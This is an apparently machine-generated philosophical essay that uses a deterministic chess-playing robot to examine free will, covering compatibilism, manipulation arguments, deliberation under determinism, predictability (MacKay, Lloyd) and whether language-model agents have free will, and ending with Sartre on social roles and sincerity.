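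Other incompatibilists are more concerned with where an action comes from. They hold that we act freely only if we are the ultimate source of at least some of our choices, and that nobody is if every choice has causes reaching back beyond the agent's control. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, the worry is that determinism would leave us responsible for our actions only in the way a chess-playing computer is responsible for its moves. This threatens the belief "I worked that out myself" as well as "I could push the pawn". Compatibilists answer that removing the causes would not help, because a choice with no sufficient cause would be no more under the agent's control than a roulette wheel spinning in its head.

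### Whether the robot could have pushed the pawn

Some compatibilists replied to van Inwagen that Beta is invalid. If "can" means "would if it tried", roughly as Hobbes and Locke thought, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Trying would not change the laws or the past, but it would have moved the pawn. Incompatibilists answered that Beta is more plausible than any such definition, and many compatibilists had already given up the simplest ones.

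Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a better objection in 1996. Beta implies that if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about both being true. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have. Nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land heads, because nobody can make it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But someone does have a choice about whether it fails to land heads and fails to land tails, because tossing it would make it land one way or the other. Van Inwagen conceded that Beta is invalid and redefined N. Np now means that p is true and that nobody could ever have done anything such that, if she had done it, p *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if someone had tossed it, it might have landed heads.

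David Lewis's reply, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), does not depend on the rules. Suppose the robot castled but was able to push the pawn. If it had pushed the pawn, either the past or the laws would have been different. Van Inwagen's argument seems to show that a compatibilist must therefore credit the robot with an incredible power over the past or the laws. Lewis distinguished two claims:

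- The robot was able to do something such that, if it had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- The robot was able to do something that would have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

A compatibilist is committed only to the claim that a determined agent could have acted in a way that would have required a different past. It would be incredible if the agent could have caused the past to be different, but a compatibilist need not claim that. If the robot had pushed the pawn, some voltage in its circuits would have been different a moment earlier, and that voltage would have caused the push.

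This reply defeats the charge that compatibilists believe in magic, but it does not show that the robot had the ability. An incompatibilist can say that we are able to do only what is possible given the actual past and laws of nature. Many people find that natural, but it is close to the conclusion the argument was supposed to establish.

*Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) discusses Daniel Dennett's treatment of an example from J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and thought he could have holed it. If we consider only possible worlds exactly like ours just before the putt, with the same laws, determinism leaves a single world, in which he misses. Dennett thought we should also consider worlds that differ slightly, and that Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in some of those. If we considered only identical worlds, we would have to say that a steamship travelling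 at 20 knots cannot do 25.

An engineer could apply Dennett's method to the robot by running the position again with half a second more on the clock, or with slightly different contents in memory. If the robot pushes the pawn in some of these runs, it could have pushed it in Dennett's sense. A robot whose program forbade it to touch that pawn would castle every time. Both robots castle when everything is the same, so repeating the exact conditions would not reveal this difference. Dennett and Christopher Taylor also used computer chess to make their case. As The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* recounts, they described a computer that plays the same series of games each time it restarts, and denied that "I could have done otherwise" is always false in a universe like that.

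Steward thinks that Dennett's framework is too crude for the ways we use "can" and "could", and that his argument establishes at best a much weaker conclusion than he wanted. An incompatibilist can agree that the robot would have pushed the pawn in a slightly different situation, but denies that it could have done so in the situation it was in.

### Having the will one wants

Harry Frankfurt tried to make this dispute unnecessary. In a 1969 paper, he imagined a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, a powerful man called Black is ready to intervene if Jones shows any sign of deciding differently. Jones never does, so Black doesn't intervene. Frankfurt thought Jones could not have done otherwise but was still responsible for what he did, because Black played no part in it.

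Critics reply that Black never uses his power to take away Jones's alternatives, so Jones can still do otherwise, though he is always at risk of losing that ability. Whether or not they are right, the story distinguishes having alternatives from being the author of an action. If an operator is ready to override the robot whenever it starts to prefer the pawn push, and the robot castles without his help, we may doubt that it could have pushed the pawn, but we have no new reason to doubt that it worked out the move itself.

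In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt considered what makes a will one's own. People want things, but they also want to have, or not to have, some of their wants. Frankfurt defined a person's will as the desire that actually moves that person to act. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to move him, but the desire for the drug does instead. His will is therefore not the will he wants, and he may truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires prevails. Frankfurt called such a person a wanton, and he put animals and very young children in the same class. On this account, a person has free will when he is free to have the will he wants.

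Frankfurt thought that a person could have the will he wants even if causes determined that he had it, and he saw no paradox in someone or something else being responsible for his having it.

The chess robot is what Frankfurt called a wanton. It may prefer castling because its program gives great weight to the king's safety, but it has no attitude towards that weighting. The robot's skill does not change this, since Frankfurt allowed that a wanton may reason very well. If "it is up to me" means that the robot has the will it wants, the belief is false for a reason unrelated to determinism.

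A programmer could give the robot more of what Frankfurt required. Suppose a second routine reviews the robot's games, finds that it captures pawns too greedily, and forms a preference that king safety determine its moves instead. If the robot can then change its own weights, and castles because of the change, it has the will it wants. If the programmer has locked the weights and the robot keeps capturing pawns, it resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

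Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, and asked why it should represent the person any better than the desires it is about. The robot's second routine is likewise just another routine. Frankfurt thought a person could settle the matter by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. It is unclear what would count as such a commitment in the robot, other than the second routine overriding the first.

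### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List does not follow Frankfurt in giving up alternatives. According to legend, Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took this as a free act by someone who could not have acted otherwise. List thinks that Luther could have withdrawn, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. He therefore proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

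- **Intentional agency:** the agent acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that the agent could take.
- **Causal control:** the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List argues that a deterministic machine can meet the second condition, because a system can be deterministic when described in full detail and indeterministic when described in less. Suppose the agent-level description of the robot is that it rates the two moves about equally and has a minute left on its clock. Many exact states of its circuits fit this description. From one of them, the program leads to castling. From another, which differs in a single voltage, it leads to the pawn push. The agent-level state therefore has two possible successors, although each exact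 state has only one. According to List, the possibilities relevant to free will are those that are open given the agent-level state.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to more than agents. "The coin is in the air" is also a coarse description with two possible successors, and the coin doesn't choose how it lands. List can exclude the coin because it fails the other two conditions. An incompatibilist's objection is harder to answer. The robot was in fact in s1, and the agent-level description leaves its move open only because it omits the voltage that determined the move.

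List answers that when political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another and that she chose between them based on her preferences. If the best explanations of what people do assume alternatives, that is evidence that the alternatives are real, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. This is a reasonable way to argue, but the explanations may not require real alternatives. A political scientist could explain the vote equally well by assuming that the voter *would* have chosen differently if her preferences had been different, which no incompatibilist denies.

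Causal control is easier for the robot. An intention is a difference-making cause of an act if the agent would not have performed the act without it, but would still have performed the act with it in similar circumstances. The reply to Malcolm showed that a different rating would have led the robot to a different move. The robot would still have castled with the same rating and slightly different voltages elsewhere in its circuits. The rating, rather than the exact pattern of voltages, is therefore the difference-making cause of the move.

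Nevertheless, List denies that a chess computer has free will. We can describe it as considering the permitted moves and choosing the best, but he thinks we can explain its behaviour equally well without mentioning choice, by describing a device that maps each position to the next by a fixed rule. The same goes for a thermostat. He would attribute free will to a system only when treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better. On his account, then, the robot is wrong to believe itself free, even though he thinks determinism is no obstacle to freedom.

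His own standard may not support this verdict. He acknowledges in a note that if we have to mention the computer's goal to state the fixed rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the description. For a strong program, nobody can write out the rule position by position, and the only practical way to state it is to say that the machine plays the move it rates highest. He also says that we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that explanations without agency are infeasible. An opponent who wants to know why the robot castled is in roughly that situation, whereas the thermostat has only two settings and a short mechanical explanation.

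### Agents built on language models

List aims to provide criteria and does not claim that any current AI system meets them. Large language models, which produce text by predicting how it continues, might seem to fail the first condition because their answers can change with the wording of a question. He replies that accurate internal representations could help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. One study he cites found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. Many systems act only when someone prompts them, but he thinks such a system could have free will while making choices and be dormant in between, like a hibernating animal.

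Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, makes the stronger claim. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he applies the same three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans, and argues that these agents have "functional free will". According to Neuroscience News, his two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we have to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

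The fictional drone can illustrate the conditions, but it cannot be evidence that anything meets them, because whoever made it up decides what it can do. Voyager is a better test because it is a real system. But the only reason an observer needs to assume that Voyager chooses between digging and building may be that she cannot follow its calculations. List treats the usefulness of such an assumption as evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent, so better evidence could still count against Voyager's agency.

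List broadly agrees with Martela but rejects the term "functional free will". Martela contrasts it with "physical free will", and List worries that this makes the functional kind sound like a lesser version of the real thing. He thinks there is no physical kind, because free will is a feature of agents and has no place in a description of particles, so he would drop the adjective and call it free will. An incompatibilist would object, because she thinks free will requires alternatives consistent with the agent's exact physical state.

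### When somebody planned the act

None of these accounts sets a condition on where the agent's goals came from. Derk Pereboom used this omission against compatibilists in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. Plum always meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For example, he wants to act on the desire that moves him, and he would have responded to some reasons for sparing her.

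In the first case, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to control Plum's thinking directly and make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly and have not interfered since. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that his act results from causes beyond his control in every case.

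The chess robot is most like the second Plum, since someone programmed it and then left it to run. Alfred Mele designed a purer example of the same kind. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the deterministic laws and the state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote to create in a woman called Mary to bring the event about. The zygote grows into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully, does what he judges best, and so causes the event. Many people feel that he did not act freely. Bert matches Ernie atom for atom, faces the same circumstances and reaches the same decision, but no goddess planned him. If Ernie was not free and nothing relevant separates the two men, Bert was not free either.

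Some compatibilists accept that the manipulated person is unfree but deny that ordinary people are in the same position. Depending on the details of the case, the first Plum may no longer control his own actions. Someone conditioned from birth to accept a low place in society may be unable to see other ways of living as real options. Determinism by itself doesn't take away anyone's control or stop them from seeing other options. But this reply doesn't work for Ernie, because Mele stipulates that Ernie's abilities are at least as good as normal.

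Oisin Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) therefore look for a difference in what caused the act. If Diana had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote, so what Ernie does depends on her plan, and it would still do so if many of his circumstances were different. What Bert does doesn't depend in this way on anything in his distant past.

Others, such as Michael McKenna, resist the verdict. His "hard-line" reply is that if the fourth Plum is responsible, and the earlier Plums do not differ from him in any way that matters, then they are responsible too. Similarly, Bert meets every ordinary test for acting freely, so we could infer from his freedom that Ernie is also free. Mele's argument gives us no reason to infer instead that Bert is unfree because Ernie is, unless our intuition about Ernie is more trustworthy than our judgement of Bert. It may well not be, since nobody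 has experience of people designed by a goddess with perfect foreknowledge. The hard-line reply is much harder to accept for the first Plum, whose controllers intervene while he thinks.

### Whether a programmer makes things worse

Under the consequence argument, having a programmer makes no special difference, because an agent has no more choice about the laws of nature than about its program. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2018) likewise thinks that the idea of a program behind living things and the idea of laws governing them seem to conflict with freedom in the same way. He suggests that we hesitate to attribute free will to computers mainly because a program determines what they do next, so another machine could compute it. Making the program random would not help, because random action is not free action. His solution is an agent that randomly recombines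 its memories to simulate possible futures. This would not apply to a robot whose every move is fixed.

For compatibilists, it matters how much of the robot's behavior the programmer controlled. In 1975, Frankfurt distinguished between a manipulator who steers someone continuously, like a marionette, and one who gives him a stable character and then leaves him to respond to the world. He thought that someone manipulated in the second way could be free and responsible. Most chess programmers are like the second manipulator but know far less than Diana. The programmer chose how the robot would evaluate positions, and probably never imagined the one in which it castled. If she had hoped for a pawn push in that position, the same program would still have castled. But if she had put castling in the robot's list of openings because she wanted it to castle on move eight, the move would have followed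 her wishes, and she would have a better claim to it than the robot.

Nature can also leave an agent with less freedom than a programmer would. If an accidental fault in a memory chip locked the robot's weights, the robot could no longer revise them. A programmer who restored that ability would make the robot freer in Frankfurt's sense. Being programmed is therefore no worse in itself than being determined by nature, though it is worse when the programmer keeps control, aims at a particular act, or leaves out abilities that freedom requires.

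### What the robot gets right

For van Inwagen, "I could push the pawn" and "it is up to me" are both false. Lewis's distinction and Dennett's method allow both to be true if the robot's own comparison decided the move. List would call them false for a simple chess machine but possibly true for a more complex one. "I worked that out myself" is easier to defend, provided that the comparison produced the move. Incompatibilists who require an ultimate source would object only if the robot also meant that it was the ultimate source of its choice.

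If "free" can mean either authorship or exemption from causes, the robot's belief that it is free is plainly true in the first sense and false in the second. It is less clear whether "could" also has two such senses. A native speaker of Estonian can truthfully say that she can speak Finnish, meaning that she could easily learn it, and also that she can't, meaning that she doesn't know it well enough to work as an interpreter. Perhaps compatibilists and incompatibilists likewise hold different facts fixed when they ask what the robot could do. Van Inwagen rejects this reconciliation. He says that both sides mean what ordinary people mean when they consider their options and believe they are able to take each one, so he and Lewis cannot both be right.

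The robot's belief need not have that meaning. If the robot keeps the belief after learning that an exact copy would castle, it may believe only that it would have pushed the pawn if it had rated that move higher, which is true. Van Inwagen could accept that and still deny that the robot has the same belief about itself that people have about themselves when they deliberate.

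## Whether the belief survives learning that one is determined

Suppose a technician gives the chess robot a complete listing of its own program, and the robot can understand it. The robot may learn from the opening lines that the program fixes its moves, but run out of time on its clock long before it works out which move comes next. Some philosophers think that merely knowing its moves are determined would put the robot in an impossible position, because nobody can choose without believing that the choice is free.

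### Kant's idea of freedom and the two doors

Kant made the best-known statement of this kind in the third part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that a being that reasons about what to do has to regard its reason as the author of its own principles, independent of outside influences. If it thought something else was directing its judgement, it could not regard the judgement as its own. A rational being therefore cannot have a will of its own "except under the idea of freedom". Kant held that a being that can act only under this idea is bound by the same moral laws as a free one, so his argument did not require a proof that the will is free.

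Some later philosophers took the idea of freedom to include a belief that one's choices have no causes. Hector-Neri Castañeda allowed that this belief might be an illusion, but said that if so "the universe is ugly", because we have to assume something false whenever we think about what to do. Van Inwagen wrote that people who reject free will contradict their own theory with everything they deliberately say or do. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, philosophers in the free will debate agree that rational deliberation presupposes some belief in freedom, but disagree about the content of that belief.

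Van Inwagen imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but does not know which is which. The philosopher Dana Nelkin remarks that he can deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but seemingly not about which door to open. A determinist appears to be in his position whenever she makes a choice, since she believes all her options but one are closed and does not know which one is open. If the man can't deliberate, neither can she, and a robot that has learned about its program should stop comparing castling with the pawn push.

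### What a chooser has to believe

An obvious reply is that determinists deliberate every day. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, reports that he rationally worked out what to wear one morning while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. Opponents can accept that he deliberated but deny that he did so rationally. Rational deliberation requires the relevant beliefs to be consistent, so nobody can rationally consider flying home under her own power while believing that human beings can't fly. The remaining question is whether deliberating commits anyone to a belief that contradicts determinism.

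In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) argued that deliberating does not require believing that one's choice is undetermined. He imagined a hiker who stops at a fork in the path while a companion questions him. The hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, that he cannot yet tell which he will take, and that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. In Kapitan's view, the hiker is assuming that he would take a given path if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will take it. He can assume both without having any view about causes he is unaware of.

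Both assumptions are needed. Nadia knows she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, chocolate gives her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her, although choosing it would be effective.

Suppose Nadia has 32 flavours of ice cream to choose from, and an astrologer has convinced her that she is already determined not to choose a certain one of them, without telling her which. If deliberating required her to believe that each choice was undetermined, she could no longer deliberate. Kapitan found this conclusion unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get whichever flavour she picks. A full determinist differs from Nadia only in believing that she is determined not to choose 31 of the flavours, again without knowing which.

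Kapitan suspected that the opposing view owes some of its appeal to an ambiguity. "The robot does not believe that its castling is determined" can mean that it lacks this belief, or that it believes its castling is *un*determined. While it deliberates, the robot must not believe that it is determined to castle, or it would regard the matter as closed, but it doesn't follow that it must believe its castling is undetermined. It can believe that its program fixes which move it will make without believing that the program fixes castling or that it fixes the alternative.

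Derk Pereboom, who used the four cases about Plum against compatibilism, nevertheless thinks that a determined agent can deliberate rationally while knowing that it is determined. He set out two conditions in a 2008 paper and refined them in a 2014 book, whose version Caruso adopts:

- Openness: for each action the agent is considering, she is certain neither that she will do it nor that she will not. Her doing it is also consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it conflicts with one, she does not believe that it does.
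- Efficacy: when she is deciding between two actions, she believes of each that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would do it because of that deliberation.

A proposition is settled for an agent when she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it.

The man in the room meets the openness condition. He is not certain whether he will leave by the left door, and his leaving by it is consistent with everything he regards as settled, including that one of the doors is locked. He does not meet the efficacy condition, because he can't believe that he would leave by whichever door he judged best when one of them is locked. The robot meets both conditions. It does not know which move its program will produce, and it can correctly believe that if its comparison favoured the pawn push, its arm would push the pawn.

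The 2019 article *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* criticizes this reply, concluding that Pereboom still can't explain why it is irrational to deliberate in one kind of case and rational in the other. A critic might say that if the program ensures that the robot will not judge the pawn push best, then that judgement is as closed to the robot as the locked door is to van Inwagen's man. But suppose a man knows that a reliable device has predicted which door he will decide on and locked the other. Like van Inwagen's man, he believes that one door is impassable and does not know which. He still has good reason to think about where each door leads, because he can expect the door he settles on to open. Van Inwagen's man can't deliberate because the lock has nothing to do with what he decides, whereas the robot's program rules out one of the moves only through the robot's own comparison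 of them.

Chevarie-Cossette argues in *Sceptical Deliberations* that people who think they never have true alternatives cannot deliberate entirely rationally, because deliberating is connected to deciding. Whether this applies to the robot depends on what deciding involves. If deciding means selecting among acts that are each possible given the whole past, a robot that knows its program can't consistently believe it is deciding anything. It can if deciding means selecting among acts that it would perform if it judged them best.

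Yishai Cohen proposed in 2018 that an agent cannot rationally deliberate if she believes that deterministic manipulation will produce whatever she does. A robot that finds its programmer's name at the top of its program listing believes something similar. Caruso thinks such an agent can still deliberate, and that deliberation and free will require her to be the source of her act in different senses. The robot's situation supports him, because even if it knows who wrote its rules for rating positions, it still has to rate the positions to learn which move is better.

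The robot need not be ignorant of its next move either. If it has castled in 90 of 100 similar positions, it can think that it will probably castle and still compare the moves, since Pereboom's openness condition rules out only certainty about which move it will make. Some philosophers deny that anyone can rationally assign probabilities to a choice while deliberating about it, but Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

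### Being told what one will choose

Someone could try to make the robot certain by telling it the move. Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, thought there was a limit to what anyone could tell a chooser. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, traces the idea to a meeting of the Ratio Club in London in about 1952. MacKay had tried to imagine inspecting any part of his own brain at will, and realised that he could never see certain states of his visual system, because seeing them would change them. The same problem arises for whatever part of the brain represents a person's beliefs. An observer could describe that part completely and accurately, but if the person came to believe the description, that part would change and the description would be out of date.

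MacKay applied this to choice in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He supposed for the sake of argument that the brain is deterministic and that an observer knows its state and laws. The observer deduces that a woman is about to choose porridge rather than prunes, and he is right to regard this as inevitable. However, his deduction starts from a brain that has not heard the prediction. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is in a different state and the deduction no longer applies to it.

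In MacKay's terms, a statement has an unconditional claim to your assent only if you would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. His example was the time of tonight's sunset, since the sun will set then whatever you think. He argued that no complete prediction of the woman's choice meets this standard for her until she has made up her mind, although she can accept afterwards that the observer was right. He concluded that the outcome was open for her and that she was free in a real sense. He thought this also distinguished voluntary acts from sneezes and blinks, which someone could in principle predict correctly even if they told us the prediction beforehand.

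The observer might try to allow for the effect of telling her. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans examined this kind of prediction in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (1970), a criticism of MacKay. The logic is easiest to follow with the robot. Let *p* be the move that a technician announces, and let f(*p*) be the move that the robot makes after hearing the announcement. The announcement is true only if:

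```
p = f(p)
```

If the robot is built to defy every announcement, it pushes the pawn when it hears "castle" and castles when it hears "pawn", so the equation has no solution and the technician can't correctly announce the robot's move. If the robot castles whatever it hears, "castle" is a solution. Landsberg and Evans pointed out that a defiant system is easy to program, since a computer need only print 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. Nobody would call that computer free just because we can't correctly tell it what it will print.

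MacKay argued that even a prediction that allows for being believed has no unconditional claim to assent. Suppose the observer finds a prediction that will come true if the woman believes it. She would be correct to believe it but not mistaken to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. This argument works if the prediction describes her whole state, including her belief in the prediction, but not if it describes only an act she would perform whether or not she believed it. The robot that ignores announcements will castle whether or not it believes the technician, so it would be mistaken to disbelieve him.

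Some people are like that robot about the things that matter most to them. Luther might have refused to recant whatever anyone predicted. By MacKay's test, his refusal would then count as the same kind of event as a sneeze, even though it came from his convictions.

Coghill raises a different difficulty for MacKay's definition of freedom, which requires that the woman could falsify a prediction if she knew of it. If the observer has found a prediction that she is certain to believe on hearing it, she cannot disbelieve it, even if her disbelief would falsify it.

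In a 1971 reply to his critics, MacKay also conceded that distant observers who keep their prediction secret can be correct about what the agent will choose and believe, and that she would be deluding herself if she thought she had the power to falsify it. He did not think this damaged his position, because the agent is not bound to accept a prediction that is kept from her. The robot can still believe that, for some of its choices, nobody could announce the outcome in a form it would have to accept. But given this concession, it can't infer that the outcome is not already fixed, since the technician may have secretly predicted it correctly.

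### Working it out from the program

With the listing in front of it, the robot could try to work out the move itself, without a technician telling it. McDermott's regress was meant to show that a system cannot contain a complete model of itself. Lloyd's argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) relies instead on how long prediction takes, so it applies even to a robot that has its whole program available.

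Lloyd treats anything that makes decisions as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Given a yes-or-no question, the machine answers yes, answers no or runs for ever. Turing had proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. So no general method can predict whether a decision-maker will reach a decision, let alone what the decision will be.

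A chess player can't think for ever, so Lloyd adds a version with a time limit. Each decider has T steps, and silence at the end counts as "no". Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to question k within the limit. Suppose some method could always work out f within T steps. Then we could also build a decider g that uses this method and reverses the result:

```
g(k) = NOT f(k, k)
```

Since g finishes in time, it is one of the deciders that f describes. When g is given its own number as its question, its answer is f(g, g) by the definition of f, but NOT f(g, g) by the definition of g. This is a contradiction, so any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. Lloyd remarks that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than going through it.

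Reading the program therefore gives the robot no general shortcut to knowing what it will choose. If it runs the program to find out which move it will rate highest, it has to compare castling with the pawn push, so it has already done the work of choosing by the time it knows the answer.

The result limits what a method can do in *every* case and does not show that any particular move is hard to foresee. If the robot has only one legal move, or if its list of openings supplies the move, it can find the answer immediately. The limit also applies to steps, not seconds, so a faster machine can run the same program and finish sooner. Someone who knows a person's habits may still be able to predict their choices. For years Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but his wife always knew that he would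 order the half plate of chile rellenos, and he always did.

Lloyd thinks that this inability to foresee our own decisions gives us the impression that we are free. He turns it into a test that an agent gives to itself, with four questions:

1. Am I a decider, that is, something that takes in the inputs to a decision, processes them and issues the result?
2. Do I decide by a process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
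3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. In Lloyd's view, anything that answers yes to all four is lying. The test does not measure whether the agent *is* free, and it does not require the agent to be conscious.

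A thermostat is a decider, since it turns the furnace on or off according to the temperature. But it has only two internal states and cannot model itself, so it fails. A smartphone's operating system decides which programs run, allots memory to them and to itself, and can simulate other computers if someone adds memory when it runs short. Lloyd thinks it meets all the criteria, although programmers have not set it up to answer personal questions. Someone could also wire a very simple automaton to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, but Lloyd says that the automaton would be cheating and that we need not believe it. The chess robot passes the first two questions from the start. It fails the third if it has no model of itself, but might pass once it can read its own program and run parts of it.

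None of the four questions mentions having options. Blum and Blum, unlike Lloyd, trace the feeling of freedom to recognising options and not to unpredictability. The two usually occur together, but not always. A robot asked whether a certain thirty-digit number is prime cannot answer until it has done the calculation, and by Lloyd's broad definition it counts as a decider while it does so. Yet it has no reason to think that the answer is up to it. A person doing a long division doesn't know the result in advance either, and does not feel free to choose it. And if Lloyd had noticed his own habit and sat down knowing what he would order, he might still have thought that he could have the enchiladas if he wanted them. Both cases favour the Blums. On the Blums' account, a robot that could quickly and reliably foresee its moves could go on believing itself free as long as it had options and its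 preferences decided between them, while on Lloyd's account it should lose the impression.

### The move it will not make

Suppose the robot becomes convinced, halfway through its calculation, that it is going to castle. To check that castling is the better move, it still has to ask what would happen if it pushed the pawn. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the robot will not push the pawn, "if I push the pawn, I lose my queen" and "if I push the pawn, I win at once" both count as true. A robot that reasoned with such conditionals could reject an excellent move because of a worthless argument, and it would never discover the mistake because it would not play the move.

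In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher discusses such choices and, like McCarthy, holds that a fully deterministic machine can choose by comparing consequences. He argues that the machine's choices are not futile, even though nothing can alter what it will do. The machine acts as it does because it worked out what each act would lead to, so its reasoning matters even though it could have had only one result.

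To work out what would follow from the pawn push, the robot can set up the position as it would be after the push and apply the rules of chess and what it knows about its opponent. It leaves out the fact that its program will not produce the push. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the load that would bring down a bridge, although they have made sure that no such load will cross it. The position of the pieces can make "If I pushed the pawn, I would lose my queen" true or false, and the robot can assess this claim while knowing that it will castle.

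Philosophers disagree about what a chooser should hold fixed when it considers an alternative act. In Newcomb's problem, where a scientist has already filled the boxes after watching a duplicate of the robot, the robot can consider taking both boxes while holding fixed either their contents or the scientist's accuracy. Drescher favours taking only the opaque box, because he thinks a choice can be a means to something it does not cause. Others think the contents should stay fixed because the choice can no longer affect them. Both sides let the robot consider an act it is determined not to perform, and they disagree only about what else would have been different if it had performed that act.

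### Which beliefs the robot can keep

A robot that learns it is determined can keep several of its earlier beliefs. It can consistently believe that it may castle or push the pawn for all it knows, that its move will depend on how it compares the two, and that it would push the pawn if it rated that move higher. Kapitan adds that when a person is deciding between an apple, an orange and a peach, her experience may justify her in saying that she is free as far as she can tell. Experience could not justify her in saying that she is free of all past and present conditions. A robot that believed itself free of all such conditions has to give up that belief when it reads the listing, along with the belief that an exact copy in its position might do something else.

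Once the robot knows which move it will make, it also loses the belief that either move is open for all it knows. Kapitan concludes that an omniscient being could not deliberate or choose. For the robot, the loss is usually minor, since it would have chosen by running the program anyway. People lose the same belief whenever they make up their minds.

Spinoza's explanation implied that knowing the causes of a choice in detail would remove the feeling that it was free. But if the listing shows that the robot castled because it compared the two positions, complete knowledge of the causes confirms its claim to have worked out the move. The robot has to withdraw that claim only if the move came from somewhere else, such as its list of openings.

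The belief "I could push the pawn" is harder to classify. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* observes that accounts based on what an agent knows about its own choice can explain why we seem free if we are not, or what our freedom consists in if we are. If a robot means only that, as far as it knows, it might push the pawn, it can keep the belief until it learns its move. If it means that it has the power to push the pawn, it cannot decide whether to keep the belief by reading its program. Van Inwagen and Lewis could agree about what every line of the program does and still disagree about whether the robot was able to make the other move.

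## Whether someone bound by rules can mean what they say: social roles

The chess robot says "it is up to me" because its program makes it say so. People also say many things because rules require them to. A clerk tells an applicant that the office can't accept his form, a waiter says he is delighted to see a customer, and a judge pronounces a man not guilty. Their jobs determine most of what they say, and another person in the same post would say much the same. Yet nobody concludes from this that they never mean what they say.

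By Searle's condition, an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. When the clerk says "We can't accept this form", she means that the regulations forbid it, and she believes that they do. She is sincere even if she thinks the regulations are stupid, because she has not said that they are sensible. The waiter is insincere if he is not pleased that the customer has come. Required words can therefore be sincere or insincere, depending on what the speaker believes or feels, not on who wrote the script.

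### The waiter who plays at being a waiter

Jean-Paul Sartre thought a waiter's problem with sincerity could go deeper than a false compliment. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he describes a café waiter who moves a little too quickly and precisely, leans forward a little too eagerly to take an order, and walks as stiffly as an automaton. Sartre concludes that the man is playing at being a waiter. He says the public expects a similar performance from all tradespeople, so a grocer who daydreams offends his customers because he is not wholly a grocer.

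According to Sartre, a waiter can't be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell. He knows that he has to get up at five and sweep the floor, and that he has a right to his tips. But he could stay in bed and lose his job, so he keeps the role by choosing it every morning. He is still a waiter and not a diplomat. Sartre puts this as a paradox: "I am a waiter in the mode of being what I am not."

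Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026) resolve the paradox in *‘A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis’* by distinguishing the properties someone has now from the properties that define who they are. The waiter waits at tables, but this does not define him. A student is partly defined by a degree she does not have yet. An inkwell, by contrast, is defined by the properties it has now.

Bad faith, in Sartre's sense, is a kind of self-deception that exploits this gap to escape responsibility. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff give the example of Jones, who breaks up with his partner over WhatsApp and says, "I am a coward. This is just who I am." Jones is right that he acted like a coward, but wrong to treat cowardice as a fixed trait that produced the act, as if he could not have called instead.

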